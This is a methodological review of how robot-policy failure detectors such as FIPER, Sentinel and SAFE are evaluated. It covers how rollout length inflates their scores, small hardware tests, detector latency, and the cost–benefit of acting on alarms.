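A score can benefit from elapsed time even if time isn't one of its inputs. Running sums and maximum scores do, and so do random alarms. Suppose a detector ignores the robot and has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each step. If successful episodes last 50 steps and failed ones last 150, it raises at least one alarm in 78% of failures and 40% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

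Elapsed time is legitimate evidence of failure, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble. But a simple timer already provides that evidence, so a detector is worth building only if it adds information that elapsed time doesn't give.

### The highest balanced accuracy a clock can reach

Li and colleagues derive a bound on what a clock can earn. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failed ones. A clock that raises its alarm just after step τ does so in every rollout that is still running and in no others. It therefore detects 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and raises no alarm in F_S(τ) of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is

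½ [1 − F_F(τ) + F_S(τ)] = ½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

The best alarm time is when the gap between the two shares is largest. If that gap is D, no clock can score above ½ (1 + D).

Suppose the time limit is 100 steps, five successful runs last 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 steps, and five failed runs last 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100.

| Alarm just after step | Successes already over | Failures already over | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
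|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 100% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

D is 0.6, so the ceiling is 0.8. A clock's TWA can be at most 0.53, because each failure detected after step 90 gets only a tenth of the credit.

The ceiling shows how much balanced accuracy elapsed time alone could account for. It depends only on the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts, so anyone can compute it before looking at a detector. It doesn't limit detectors that read sensors, and a high ceiling doesn't prove that a detector relies on time.

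Li and colleagues computed the ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, some of which may overlap. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successes also ran to the time limit. Faster policies won't lower the ceiling if failures still run to the limit, because shorter successes can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

### A clock inside FIPER

The ceiling relies on hindsight, since its alarm time is the one that works best on the test rollouts. To test a clock without that advantage, Li and colleagues reran FIPER, which combines scene novelty with action entropy, on its five original tasks and added a clock whose score is the number of steps so far. They calibrated the clock on the same rollouts as FIPER and chose its window and threshold type from the same options.

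| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER / clock | Ceiling for a clock | TWA: FIPER / clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 / 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 / 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 / 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 / 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 / 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 / 0.525 |
| Folding a rope (physical) | 0.850 / 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 / 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | 0.969 / 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 / 0.833 |

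The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, although its lead is statistically clear only for sorting and PushT. In PushT, every failed rollout ran to the limit of 38 steps, and both methods detected nearly all of these failures. The clock's balanced accuracy was higher because it raised no alarm in 94% of successful rollouts, compared with 44% for FIPER.

The clock never raised an alarm on the stacking task, but this is weak evidence in FIPER's favour. With the type of threshold FIPER used, a clock raises an alarm only when a rollout outlasts every calibration success, so one slow success can set the threshold too high for any rollout to exceed. A timer set to the 95th percentile of the calibration successes' lengths would have detected 99% of the stacking failures and raised false alarms in 3.5% of the successes.

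FIPER does better against the clock on TWA. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on this measure and was clearly worse on stacking and rope folding, because a clock calibrated on successful runs can't raise an alarm until most of them would have finished. TWA still rewards elapsed time to some extent. With the best alarm time chosen in hindsight, a clock could score 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both.

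FIPER doesn't simply track elapsed time, either. Li and colleagues measured the share of its detections that came after the time by which 95% of the calibration successes had ended. That share was 3% for stacking, about 20% for sorting and PushT, 34% for the rope and 70% for the chair. In every task except the chair, most of FIPER's detections came earlier than those of a timer set to that cutoff. Early alarms can still be false, though, and in PushT FIPER also raised an alarm in more than half of the successes.

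### A clock on Sentinel's rollouts

Li and colleagues ran a similar audit on the rollouts that Agia and colleagues released with Sentinel. They applied Sentinel's rule to the clock, comparing its running sum with the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful calibration rollouts. In ten PushT settings, the clock's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, while that of versions of STAC, the plan-consistency score, ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. No version of STAC and no VLM judge significantly outperformed the clock in any of the sets they could evaluate.

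The data from the physical robot pushing a chair show why. The ten successes ended between steps 12 and 24, and the ten failures between steps 40 and 84. Ten calibration successes gave the clock a threshold of 22.2 steps. It could raise an alarm only at every fourth step, so it raised one at step 24.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Average step of correct alarms | TWA |
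|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.90 | 24.0 | 0.757 |
| STAC with MMD | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.85 | 22.7 | 0.729 |
| STAC with reverse KL | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.85 | 29.5 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o judge | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 38.2 | 0.745 |

GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy, but the 95% interval for its lead over the clock runs from −0.10 to 0.20. The ranking by TWA depends on how often each method may raise an alarm. The clock's TWA fell to 0.643 when it could raise alarms only at the times GPT-4o was queried. Every failure in this set lasted longer than every success, so a timer with the right cutoff would have separated them perfectly, and the balanced accuracies can't be evidence that any detector is better than a timer.

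### Changing only the stopping rule

FIPER's and Sentinel's tasks differ in many ways besides length. To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li and colleagues ran 816 new rollouts of the VLA GR00T N1.7 on four simulated tasks. They let every rollout continue to a fixed limit and recorded when the robot first succeeded, so they could score the same rollouts twice. On the full rollouts, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When they cut each successful rollout at the moment of success, balanced accuracy rose to 0.965, and the clock detected every failure and raised false alarms in 7% of successes.

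They had planned this comparison in advance and acknowledge that the setup almost guarantees the result. Every failure lasts until the time limit, so the clock can separate failures from successes as long as the successes end earlier. The experiment is still useful because it shows how large the effect is with a real policy's completion times.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of elapsed time on a working detector. The monitor counts the planning steps since the end effector last moved more than 1 cm between consecutive plans. All 262 failures in the simulated rollouts ran to the limit of 220 steps, and the number of planning steps alone had an AUROC of 1.000. The monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over full rollouts but fell to 0.637 over only an early window, fixed separately for each task.

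That drop probably overstates the effect of length, because an early window also leaves out any later arm stalls, which the monitor is meant to detect. Even so, the 0.979 is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work as an early warning.

### Cutting rollouts to the same length

*SAFE* corrects for this by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one. In the made-up example above, the cutoff would be step 40. A clock then gives every rollout of the task the same score, so its AUROC within that task is 0.5.

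The correction can change results considerably. Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained score, the highest negative log-probability of any token, on SAFE's simulated rollouts of π0-FAST. The score's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.63.

Truncating every rollout to the length of the shortest discards most of the data, and a single quick success can set the cutoff. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout is only 16% to 24% as long as the longest. On the sorting task, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.54 within the truncated period and 0.63 among rollouts still running at the halfway point. Truncation can therefore make a detector that needs time to gather evidence look worse than it is.

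Another option is to let every rollout run for the same time regardless of outcome, as *SAFE* did on the benchmark SimplerEnv and on a physical arm. This removes the difference in length without discarding any data. However, the detector then also scores robots that have already finished the task, and an alarm at that point counts as a false alarm even though the robot would normally have stopped.

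### Comparing rollouts that are still running

Li and colleagues prefer to compare rollouts at fixed times. They choose a time, such as a quarter of the longest rollout's length, keep only the rollouts still running, and check which of them have already triggered an alarm. In the made-up example, three successes and all five failures are still running after step 50. A clock gives the same result for all eight, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

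Some signal remains under this test. At the quarter mark, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.55 for sorting and 0.60 for stacking, modestly but clearly above chance. For PushT, it was indistinguishable from chance at all three time points. STAC's versions scored 0.49 to 0.63 at the quarter mark on Sentinel's PushT rollouts. In the GR00T rollouts, elapsed time can't explain the AUROC of a simple image-novelty score, which was 0.73 at the quarter mark, 0.76 at halfway and 0.68 at the three-quarter mark.

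Much of that signal may also be available from the robot's movements. In 1,248 further GR00T rollouts on two tasks, a model that used the robot's positions and actions had an AUROC of 0.772 at the quarter mark. Adding image novelty raised it to 0.775, far short of the 0.02 gain that Li and colleagues had set as useful. They tested only one basic image score, so a VLA's embeddings or a VLM judge could still add more.

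Comparing at fixed times requires enough rollouts that are still running and will eventually succeed. In Sentinel's chair data, only two such successes were left at the quarter mark. In an earlier test with 416 GR00T rollouts, one task had four left when the plan required five, so Li and colleagues treated their main result as inconclusive. The remaining successes are also slower, which may make them harder to distinguish from failures than typical successes.

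The time at which detectors are scored affects which one looks best. For the sorting task, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over full rollouts and then at the quarter mark. The order reversed in 14 of the 15 pairs, although the reversal is not statistically clear when the clock is excluded. Scoring at a fixed time also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the damage, because a robot may have dropped the object well before the quarter mark.

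### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Even when all rollouts of a task have the same length, a detector can score well by recognising which task the robot is doing. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts of an easy task and in 10 of 100 rollouts of a hard one. A score that is always 0 for the easy task and always 1 for the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 200 rollouts, but it doesn't separate failures from successes within either task.

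This happens in SAFE's simulated rollouts. After truncation, the clock gave every rollout of a task the same score, but its AUROC across all ten tasks was still 0.59 because the tasks differ in both cutoff and failure rate. In one task, all 50 rollouts failed, so the cutoff was the full time limit. Without that task, the clock's AUROC was 0.45. Scoring each rollout only by its task's failure rate in other rollouts gave an AUROC of 0.84. Li and colleagues didn't rerun SAFE's trained detectors, so it isn't clear how much the mix of tasks affects the detectors' published results.

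The remedy is to compute the AUROC for each task and average the results. *SAFE* avoids the problem on its physical arm by using 30 successes and 30 failures for every task. But a per-task AUROC needs enough of both outcomes, and only seven of the ten simulated tasks had at least five of each. One token-probability score had a pooled AUROC of 0.634 across all ten tasks and a per-task average of 0.583 over those seven. Most of the drop came from leaving out three tasks, since pooling the remaining seven gave 0.586. Two detectors are therefore comparable only on the same tasks. Per-task results also don't show whether a single alarm threshold works for all tasks.

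### Choosing settings on separate rollouts

Choosing the settings that work best on the test rollouts can also inflate a detector's scores. Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window lengths and threshold types this way. Li and colleagues split the test rollouts in two, chose FIPER's settings on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. FIPER's TWA fell by an average of 0.04, and by 0.15 for the rope task, while its balanced accuracy barely changed.

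In the original results, FIPER had an average TWA of 0.65, and logpZO, the best competing method from earlier work, had 0.60. A drop of 0.04 would remove most of that lead, but logpZO's settings came from the same test rollouts, so its TWA would probably fall too.

*SAFE* instead tunes its settings on separate rollouts of the seen tasks. This is the better practice, but it requires setting aside labelled failures. With 20 rollouts per physical task, each half contains only ten. Small calibration sets also add uncertainty. For the versions of STAC, the typical 95% interval for balanced accuracy widened from 0.19 to 0.27 when Li and colleagues accounted for random variation in the calibration rollouts as well as the test rollouts.

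### A checklist

The first two steps need no detector, so a reader can run them on any published set of rollouts that includes lengths and outcomes.

1. Check when rollouts stop, and what share of the successes and of the failures reach the time limit.
2. Compute ½ (1 + D) from the lengths. If it is well above 0.5, don't take balanced accuracy or AUROC over full rollouts as evidence of early warning.
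3. Run a clock through the detector's own window, calibration and threshold. Also try a plain timer set to the 95th percentile of the calibration successes' lengths, in case the detector's threshold type silences the clock.
4. Compare the detector's TWA with the clock's, and allow both to raise alarms at the same moments.
5. Compare rollouts that are still running at several fixed times, chosen in advance, and report how many successes and failures remain at each. If too few successes remain, cut all rollouts to the length of the shortest.
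6. Compute results for each task before averaging, and use the same tasks for every detector.
7. Choose windows, threshold types and other settings on rollouts that play no part in the final test.
8. Give an interval for the difference between the detector and the clock, and include the uncertainty from the calibration rollouts.

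## Results on physical robots

Physical tests of failure detectors are small because each rollout takes a person's time. Xu and colleagues used up to 2,000 test rollouts for each simulated setting but at most 50 for each physical one. The table lists the main physical tests. They use different measures, so the results in the last column can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Study and detector | Robot and task | Calibration successes | Test rollouts | Main result |
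|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues, Sentinel | A mobile arm pushes a chair under a table | 10 | 20 | 10 of 10 failures detected, 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
| Römer and colleagues, FIPER | The same chair recordings | 10 | 20 | Detection rate 100%, false-alarm rate 7% |
| Römer and colleagues, FIPER | An arm folds a rope into a pretzel | 10 | 20 | Detection rate 100%, false-alarm rate 30% |
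| Xu and colleagues, FAIL-Detect | Two arms fold a towel or wipe up a spill | 14 to 30 | 20 or 50 per setting | Accuracy of about 74% for the best score in each setting |
| *SAFE*, SAFE-MLP | One arm, 13 tasks | Not needed for AUROC | 780, including those used for training | AUROC 0.87 on seen tasks, 0.64 on unseen tasks |
| Seligmann and colleagues, VLA-FAIL | Six tasks, two VLAs | Not needed for this measure | Roughly 80 per policy | Precision–recall area from 0.63 to 0.93 on three of the tasks |
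| Bhardwaj and colleagues, progress probe | One arm, six tasks | Not needed for AUROC | 120 | AUROC 0.78 for single moments |

### Pushing a chair

The robot in the chair test, a seven-jointed arm on a mobile base, has to push the chair until the seat is tucked under a round table. Its diffusion policy learned the task from 15 videos of people and takes as input a 3D point cloud from a fixed depth camera. To cause failures, Agia and colleagues placed the chair in starting positions outside those in the videos. The chair then tended to swing to one side when the robot pushed it.

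| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sampled actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Distance to the closest new plan | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9.5 s |
| STAC (reverse KL) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o judging video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (STAC or GPT-4o) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

STAC missed two of the ten failures and GPT-4o missed a different one, so together they caught all ten. Agia and colleagues paired STAC, which scores consistency, with GPT-4o, which judges progress, hoping that each would catch failures the other missed. These results fit that hope, although the evidence is only the three rollouts that one of the two missed.

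Sentinel's average alarm came after every successful attempt would have ended, which is why a simple clock did about as well on these recordings. In Li and colleagues' reanalysis, STAC's average alarm came at step 29.5, which corresponds to the 9.8 seconds in the table, so the robot took about three steps per second. At that rate, the successful attempts lasted 4 to 8 seconds and the failed ones 13 to 28.

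Including the 14 seconds GPT-4o took to reply, a typical verdict would have arrived about 27 seconds into the attempt, around the time the longest failure ended.

When Römer and colleagues tested STAC on the same recordings, it detected all ten failures but had a 25% false-alarm rate. They used MMD instead of reverse KL and a sliding window instead of a running sum, and averaged the results over ten thresholds. Li and colleagues used MMD with the running sum and got nine detections and two false alarms. On these 20 rollouts, the choice of settings can evidently change the results as much as the choice of detector.

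Every chair in the test set started in an unfamiliar position, so the recordings also show how often novelty scores raise false alarms over harmless changes. PCA-kmeans raised an alarm in every successful run and RND in 39% of them. Action entropy alone had a false-alarm rate of 40%. FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both RND and entropy are high, had a rate of 7% on this task.

### What ten out of ten establishes

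Detecting ten failures out of ten doesn't show that a detector catches nearly every failure. If its true detection rate is p, it catches ten independent failures in a row with probability p¹⁰. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The interval therefore runs from 69% to 100%. Sentinel's ten detections are compatible with a detector that misses three failures in ten.

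The same method gives wide intervals for other small tests. The last two rows come from Ahmed and colleagues' cup-stacking test.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 10 of 10 failures detected | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| STAC, 8 of 10 failures detected | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Sentinel, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Sparse-feature monitor, 8 of 11 failures detected | 73% | 39% to 94% |
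| Sparse-feature monitor, 1 false alarm in 8 successes | 13% | 0.3% to 53% |

The intervals for Sentinel and for STAC alone overlap so much that the test can't show how much GPT-4o adds to the detection rate. Even these intervals are probably too narrow to predict results on another day, because they treat rollouts recorded in one place as independent and leave out the chance error from setting a threshold with only ten successes.

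A convincing test needs many more rollouts. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of failures, a team needs to record 29 failures and detect all 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a detection rate of 95%, it needs 59. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 successful rollouts without an alarm. Any miss or false alarm raises the number required.

### Ropes, towels and spills

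In their second physical task, Römer and colleagues had a Franka arm fold a rope into a pretzel with three crossings. They caused failures by moving the rope or twisting it around its own axis before the attempt. Moving it led to eight failures, and twisting it led to two. The twisted rope bends differently and springs back after the robot puts one end down, but it looks normal at first, so a detector that checks only the first image would miss the twist.

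FIPER and action entropy alone both detected all ten rope failures. FIPER's alarms came about 14 planning steps later, and its false-alarm rate was only slightly lower, at 30% instead of 36%. Waiting for the novelty score therefore helped very little on this task, unlike on the chair task.

Xu and colleagues used two Franka arms on longer tasks. In one, the arms fold a red towel twice and push it into a corner of the table. In the other, one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill with a towel. In ordinary conditions, the towel-folding policy succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts. This left only two failures to detect, so the researchers made the tasks harder.

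| Change | Policy | Rollouts in the larger test set | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person pulls the towel after the first fold | Flow matching | 50 | 5 |
| The towel starts crumpled, with a spatula beside it | Flow matching | 50 | 21 |
| The cleaning towel is green instead of white or grey | Diffusion | 50 | 30 |

The first row has only five failures, so a single miss lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, and the row is weak evidence about detection. The other two rows are among the better hardware samples for a single task. Xu and colleagues show the detection and false-alarm rates for each setting only as bar charts, so exact comparisons with other studies aren't possible.

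They rank the scores by two measures of accuracy in each of six combinations of setting and threshold, for 12 comparisons in total. Their learned score, logpZO, was among the top three in 10 of them and PCA-kmeans in 9. In simulation, logpZO was among the top three in 12 of 16 comparisons and PCA-kmeans in 3. Training an extra network thus had a much less clear advantage on hardware, although logpZO still came first in five comparisons and PCA-kmeans in only two. With so few rollouts, some of this ranking must be due to chance.

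### VLAs on physical arms

*SAFE* reports the largest of these tests. A Franka arm ran a version of π0-FAST trained on DROID, a public dataset of robot recordings, with no extra demonstrations from the test site. The 13 tasks included closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Three randomly chosen tasks served as the unseen tasks, and the results are averages over five such choices.

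The table compares these results with those for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10. All figures are AUROC.

| Score | Physical arm, seen tasks | Physical arm, unseen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Euclidean distance to nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| logpZO, fitted on successes and failures | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
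| Disagreement between single overlapping plans | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Least probable token | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Every score did much worse on unseen physical tasks than on unseen simulated ones. SAFE-MLP was still the best method, but it led nearest neighbours by only four points, and its results had a standard deviation of six points across the five splits.

*SAFE* suggests that the physical tasks are more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures have less in common. That fits the sharp drop from seen to unseen tasks. But the simulated figures may also be too high, because a score that only identifies the task can do well on those rollouts. The balanced physical test rules this out, so part of the apparent gap between simulation and hardware may come from the fairer test.

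The most surprising result is for the overlapping-plans score, which rivalled SAFE in simulation but was below chance on the physical arm, even on seen tasks. One possible reason is that the physical rollouts continued for a fixed time after the robot had finished, when a policy may have no clear plan. But the SimplerEnv rollouts also continued after the robot had finished, and the score reached about 0.70 there. A simple consistency score that works in simulation may not work on a team's physical robot.

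A refined version of the same idea, action chunk consistency (ACC), did much better in Seligmann and colleagues' tests on six physical tasks. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for three of them. Blocks requires precision, Drawer has several stages, and the Cups demonstrations solve the task in different ways. LLMD is the group's novelty score.

| Task and policy | STAC | Action entropy (ACE) | ACC | LLMD | ACC or LLMD |
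|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of ACC and LLMD works well on nearly all six tasks, although ACC alone was slightly better on average on these three. More importantly, STAC and ACE were inconsistent. With X-VLA, for example, STAC was nearly perfect on Cups but nearly useless on Drawer. The values depend partly on how often each policy failed, but the ranking of the methods also changes from row to row.

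Two other VLA detectors also did poorly in physical tests. With π0, SAFECAST did worse than calling every rollout a failure, and VLA-TuG's early detection was close to random guessing.

### Hardware compared with simulation

If hardware were simply harder, every method would score lower on it. That isn't what happened.

| Method and measure | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, detection / false-alarm rate | 95% / under 5% (PushT) | 80% / 10% (chair) |
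| GPT-4o judging video, detection / false-alarm rate | 77% / 9% and 88% / 11% (box) | 90% / 0% (chair) |
| FIPER, average balanced accuracy | 0.70 (three tasks) | 0.91 (two tasks) |
| FAIL-Detect, accuracy of the best score in each setting | About 75% | About 74% |
| SAFE-MLP with π0-FAST, AUROC on unseen tasks | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ACC with X-VLA, precision–recall area | 0.96 | 0.91 (three tasks) |
| ACC with π0.5, precision–recall area | 0.75 | 0.72 (three tasks) |
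| STAC with X-VLA, precision–recall area | 1.00 | 0.50 (three tasks) |
| STAC with π0.5, precision–recall area | 0.45 | 0.72 (three tasks) |

None of these pairs uses the same task in simulation and on hardware, so the differences can't be attributed to hardware alone. Agia and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better on the chair because real images resemble its training data more than rendered ones do. This is plausible, but a chair that swings round is also easier to see than a lid that stays slightly open. FIPER's higher accuracy on hardware comes largely from the chair task, where every failure also lasted longer than every success.

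STAC's reversal is harder to dismiss. In simulation it was perfect with X-VLA and poor with π0.5, but on the physical tasks it did better with π0.5 than with X-VLA. A team choosing a detector by simulated scores would have picked STAC for X-VLA, which would have been a very poor choice on two of the three physical tasks. ACC's averages hardly changed between simulation and hardware, which is the best evidence so far that a score's simulated accuracy can carry over to physical robots.

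### How much warning the alarms give

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the failure, but few physical tests measure whether it does. Ahmed and colleagues' sparse-feature monitor raised its alarms a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Failing attempts ran for only about that long, so the typical alarm probably came around the time the failure became visible.

LM-X, another failure detector, had a lead time of 1.54 seconds across seven tasks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. That is enough time to stop an arm automatically, but hardly enough for a person to look up, understand the situation and take over.

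Most of the published examples show failures being detected rather than predicted. In Xu and colleagues' towel task, the alarm came as an attempted fold went wrong. In *SAFE*'s physical-arm examples, it came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Such an alarm is too late to keep the object from falling, but it can still save time or prevent a second mistake.

### Computing time on a working robot

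A detector has to keep up with the policy. A robot that executes 20 actions per second and replans after every 10 makes a new plan every half second. The table compares that interval with the measured time to produce one score or verdict. The measurements come from different computers, so only large differences matter.

| Detector | Time per score or verdict | Share of a half-second interval |
|---|---|---|
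| SAFE | Under 1 ms | Under 0.2% |
| ACC and LLMD | 1 to 3 ms | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| logpZO | 33 to 40 ms | 7% to 8% |
| RoboJev, a VLM judge | 260 ms | 52% |
| Robometer, a VLM that estimates progress | 550 ms | 110% |
| STAC with 256 samples | 1,450 ms | 290% |
| GPT-4o in 2024 | 14,000 ms | 2,800% |

A judge that takes longer than the interval between plans can run beside the policy without delaying it, but its verdict will be about an old scene. In this example, the robot would have made 28 new plans by the time GPT-4o replied. Scores that need extra action samples are more of a problem because computing them takes processor time away from the policy.

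The time that sampling adds depends on the model. On one consumer graphics card, producing ten chunks instead of one took π0 1.52 times as long and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long. *SAFE* therefore left the sampling methods out of its physical tests, and Xu and colleagues left out STAC. Seligmann and colleagues ran their own sampling on recordings. As a result, some of the methods that scored highest in simulation have been tested little or not at all on a live VLA.

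Slower robots give a detector more time to run. The chair robot executed four actions per plan at about three actions per second, which leaves roughly 1.3 seconds. STAC took 1.45 seconds with a different policy, which would slightly exceed that limit, though a smaller batch might fit. But Römer and colleagues warn that a mobile robot's onboard computer may struggle to run action entropy, and even the generative policy. Their measurements come from a workstation with a high-end graphics card.

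### Rare failures and long deployments

The tests in the first table differ from ordinary work, in which a good policy succeeds for hours and then fails once. Half of the rollouts in the chair, rope and *SAFE* tests are failures. The researchers obtained these failures by altering the scene or collecting rollouts until they had enough of each outcome. This is a sensible way to measure a detection rate, but the failures may differ from those that occur when nobody is trying to cause them.

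Natural failures would take a long time to collect. At the 96% success rate of Xu and colleagues' towel-folding policy, a team would need about 1,475 rollouts to see 59 failures, the minimum needed to show a 95% detection rate. None of the tests in the first table came close to that number for a single task, and none followed one robot over weeks of normal use.

Many of the results also come from recordings. Agia and colleagues ran their detectors after the chair had been pushed, and Ward and colleagues used recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables. On a live robot, the detector's delay and the response to its alarms would affect what the robot does next. Guardian is an exception because its outputs triggered retries on a physical arm, but it checked finished steps rather than continuous motion.

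It is also unclear, as *SAFE* acknowledges, how well its detectors would work on a different robot, or on a physical robot after training in simulation. Transfer from simulation matters because a team can collect thousands of simulated failures overnight, whereas each of *SAFE*'s 390 physical failures required an attempt on a real arm.

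## Deciding whether an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm has no effect until the robot or a person responds to it, and the response can do harm as well as good. Resetting a robot saves time if it was about to fail but throws away a good attempt if it was about to succeed. A competent policy succeeds far more often than it fails, so a detector has many more chances to interrupt a success than to stop a failure.

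Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, put this trade-off in one line. If F and S are the shares of attempts that would fail and succeed without any response, and the response rescues a fraction c of the failures and disrupts a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of attempts, and acting on alarms rescues 30% of its failures but turns 2% of its successes into failures. The rescues add 1.5 percentage points to the success rate and the new failures remove 1.9, so the rate falls by 0.4 points. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 99.2% of attempts. At that rate, turning 1% of successes into failures would lower the success rate even if every original failure were rescued.

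AUROC measures neither c nor b. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting failure accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help, although it studied language-model agents rather than robot policies. Its critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic interrupted agents answering questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5%, while another's hardly changed under the best settings. The agents differed mainly in how well they coped with being interrupted.

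### The last moment at which success is likely

An alarm can also come too late to help. To measure when this happens, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built RESCUE, which saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy each time the policy plans. They then rerun the attempt from a saved state. Either the policy continues, or the robot first runs a fixed recovery script in which it freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, lifts the arm away, and hands control back to the policy.

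Small random changes to the actions make the replays differ, so running several gives a success rate. Each moment gets four replays per response, or 16 if the result is close. A moment counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the rate of success within the remaining time is at least 50%.

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, where 66 of 481 attempts failed. With continuation alone, only 14 of the 66 failures had a recoverable moment, and the last such moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the script was also available, 34 had one, and the median for the last moment rose to step 64. Whether an attempt is recoverable therefore depends on which responses are available to the robot. In the other 32 failures, neither response made success likely at any point, so even a very early alarm would have been of little use within that attempt.

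The script didn't help every policy. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable moment under either response. With two versions of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by random noise in their movements, the script lowered the number of failures with a recoverable moment from 50 to 43 of 51 and from 51 to 41 of 87.

Under continuation, each detector's alarm came after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the failures where both times existed. The last recoverable moment tends to come early, so even an alarm at a random time would have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. On the main test, the timing of a detector modelled on SAFE was indistinguishable from random.

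The last recoverable moment isn't a strict deadline either. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 20 failures more often, and in 8 of them the script's chance of success fell and later rose again.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. To find out when this is worthwhile, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all penalties in resets. They assume a penalty of 0.1 resets for a typical successful attempt. Such an attempt takes 97 steps, so the penalty per step is c = 0.1 / 97, or about 0.00103 resets.

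A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps:

saving per detected failure = c (T_f − t_d)

where T_f is the length of a failed attempt and t_d is the step at which the alarm comes. A false alarm costs an extra reset and a fresh start, minus the steps that the interrupted attempt no longer has to run:

cost per false alarm = 1 + C − c (T_s − t_s)

Here C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, T_s is how long the interrupted attempt would have taken to succeed, and t_s is the step at which the false alarm comes. If p is the failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, total savings equal total costs when

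p · d · saving = (1 − p) · f · cost

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p d / (1 − p)] · c (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c (T_s − t_s)]

The published example uses the monitor that counts planning steps since the arm last moved appreciably. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor raised an alarm in 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so each detection saved 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in attempts that would have succeeded at step 116. C was 0.297, so each false alarm cost 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets, as much as about 14 detections saved. The break-even rate is

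f* = (0.1372 × 0.879 / 0.8628) × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on test rollouts was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save about 11 resets by stopping 121 failures early but lose about 78 by interrupting 63 successes. Resets per completed task would rise from 0.297 to 0.381.

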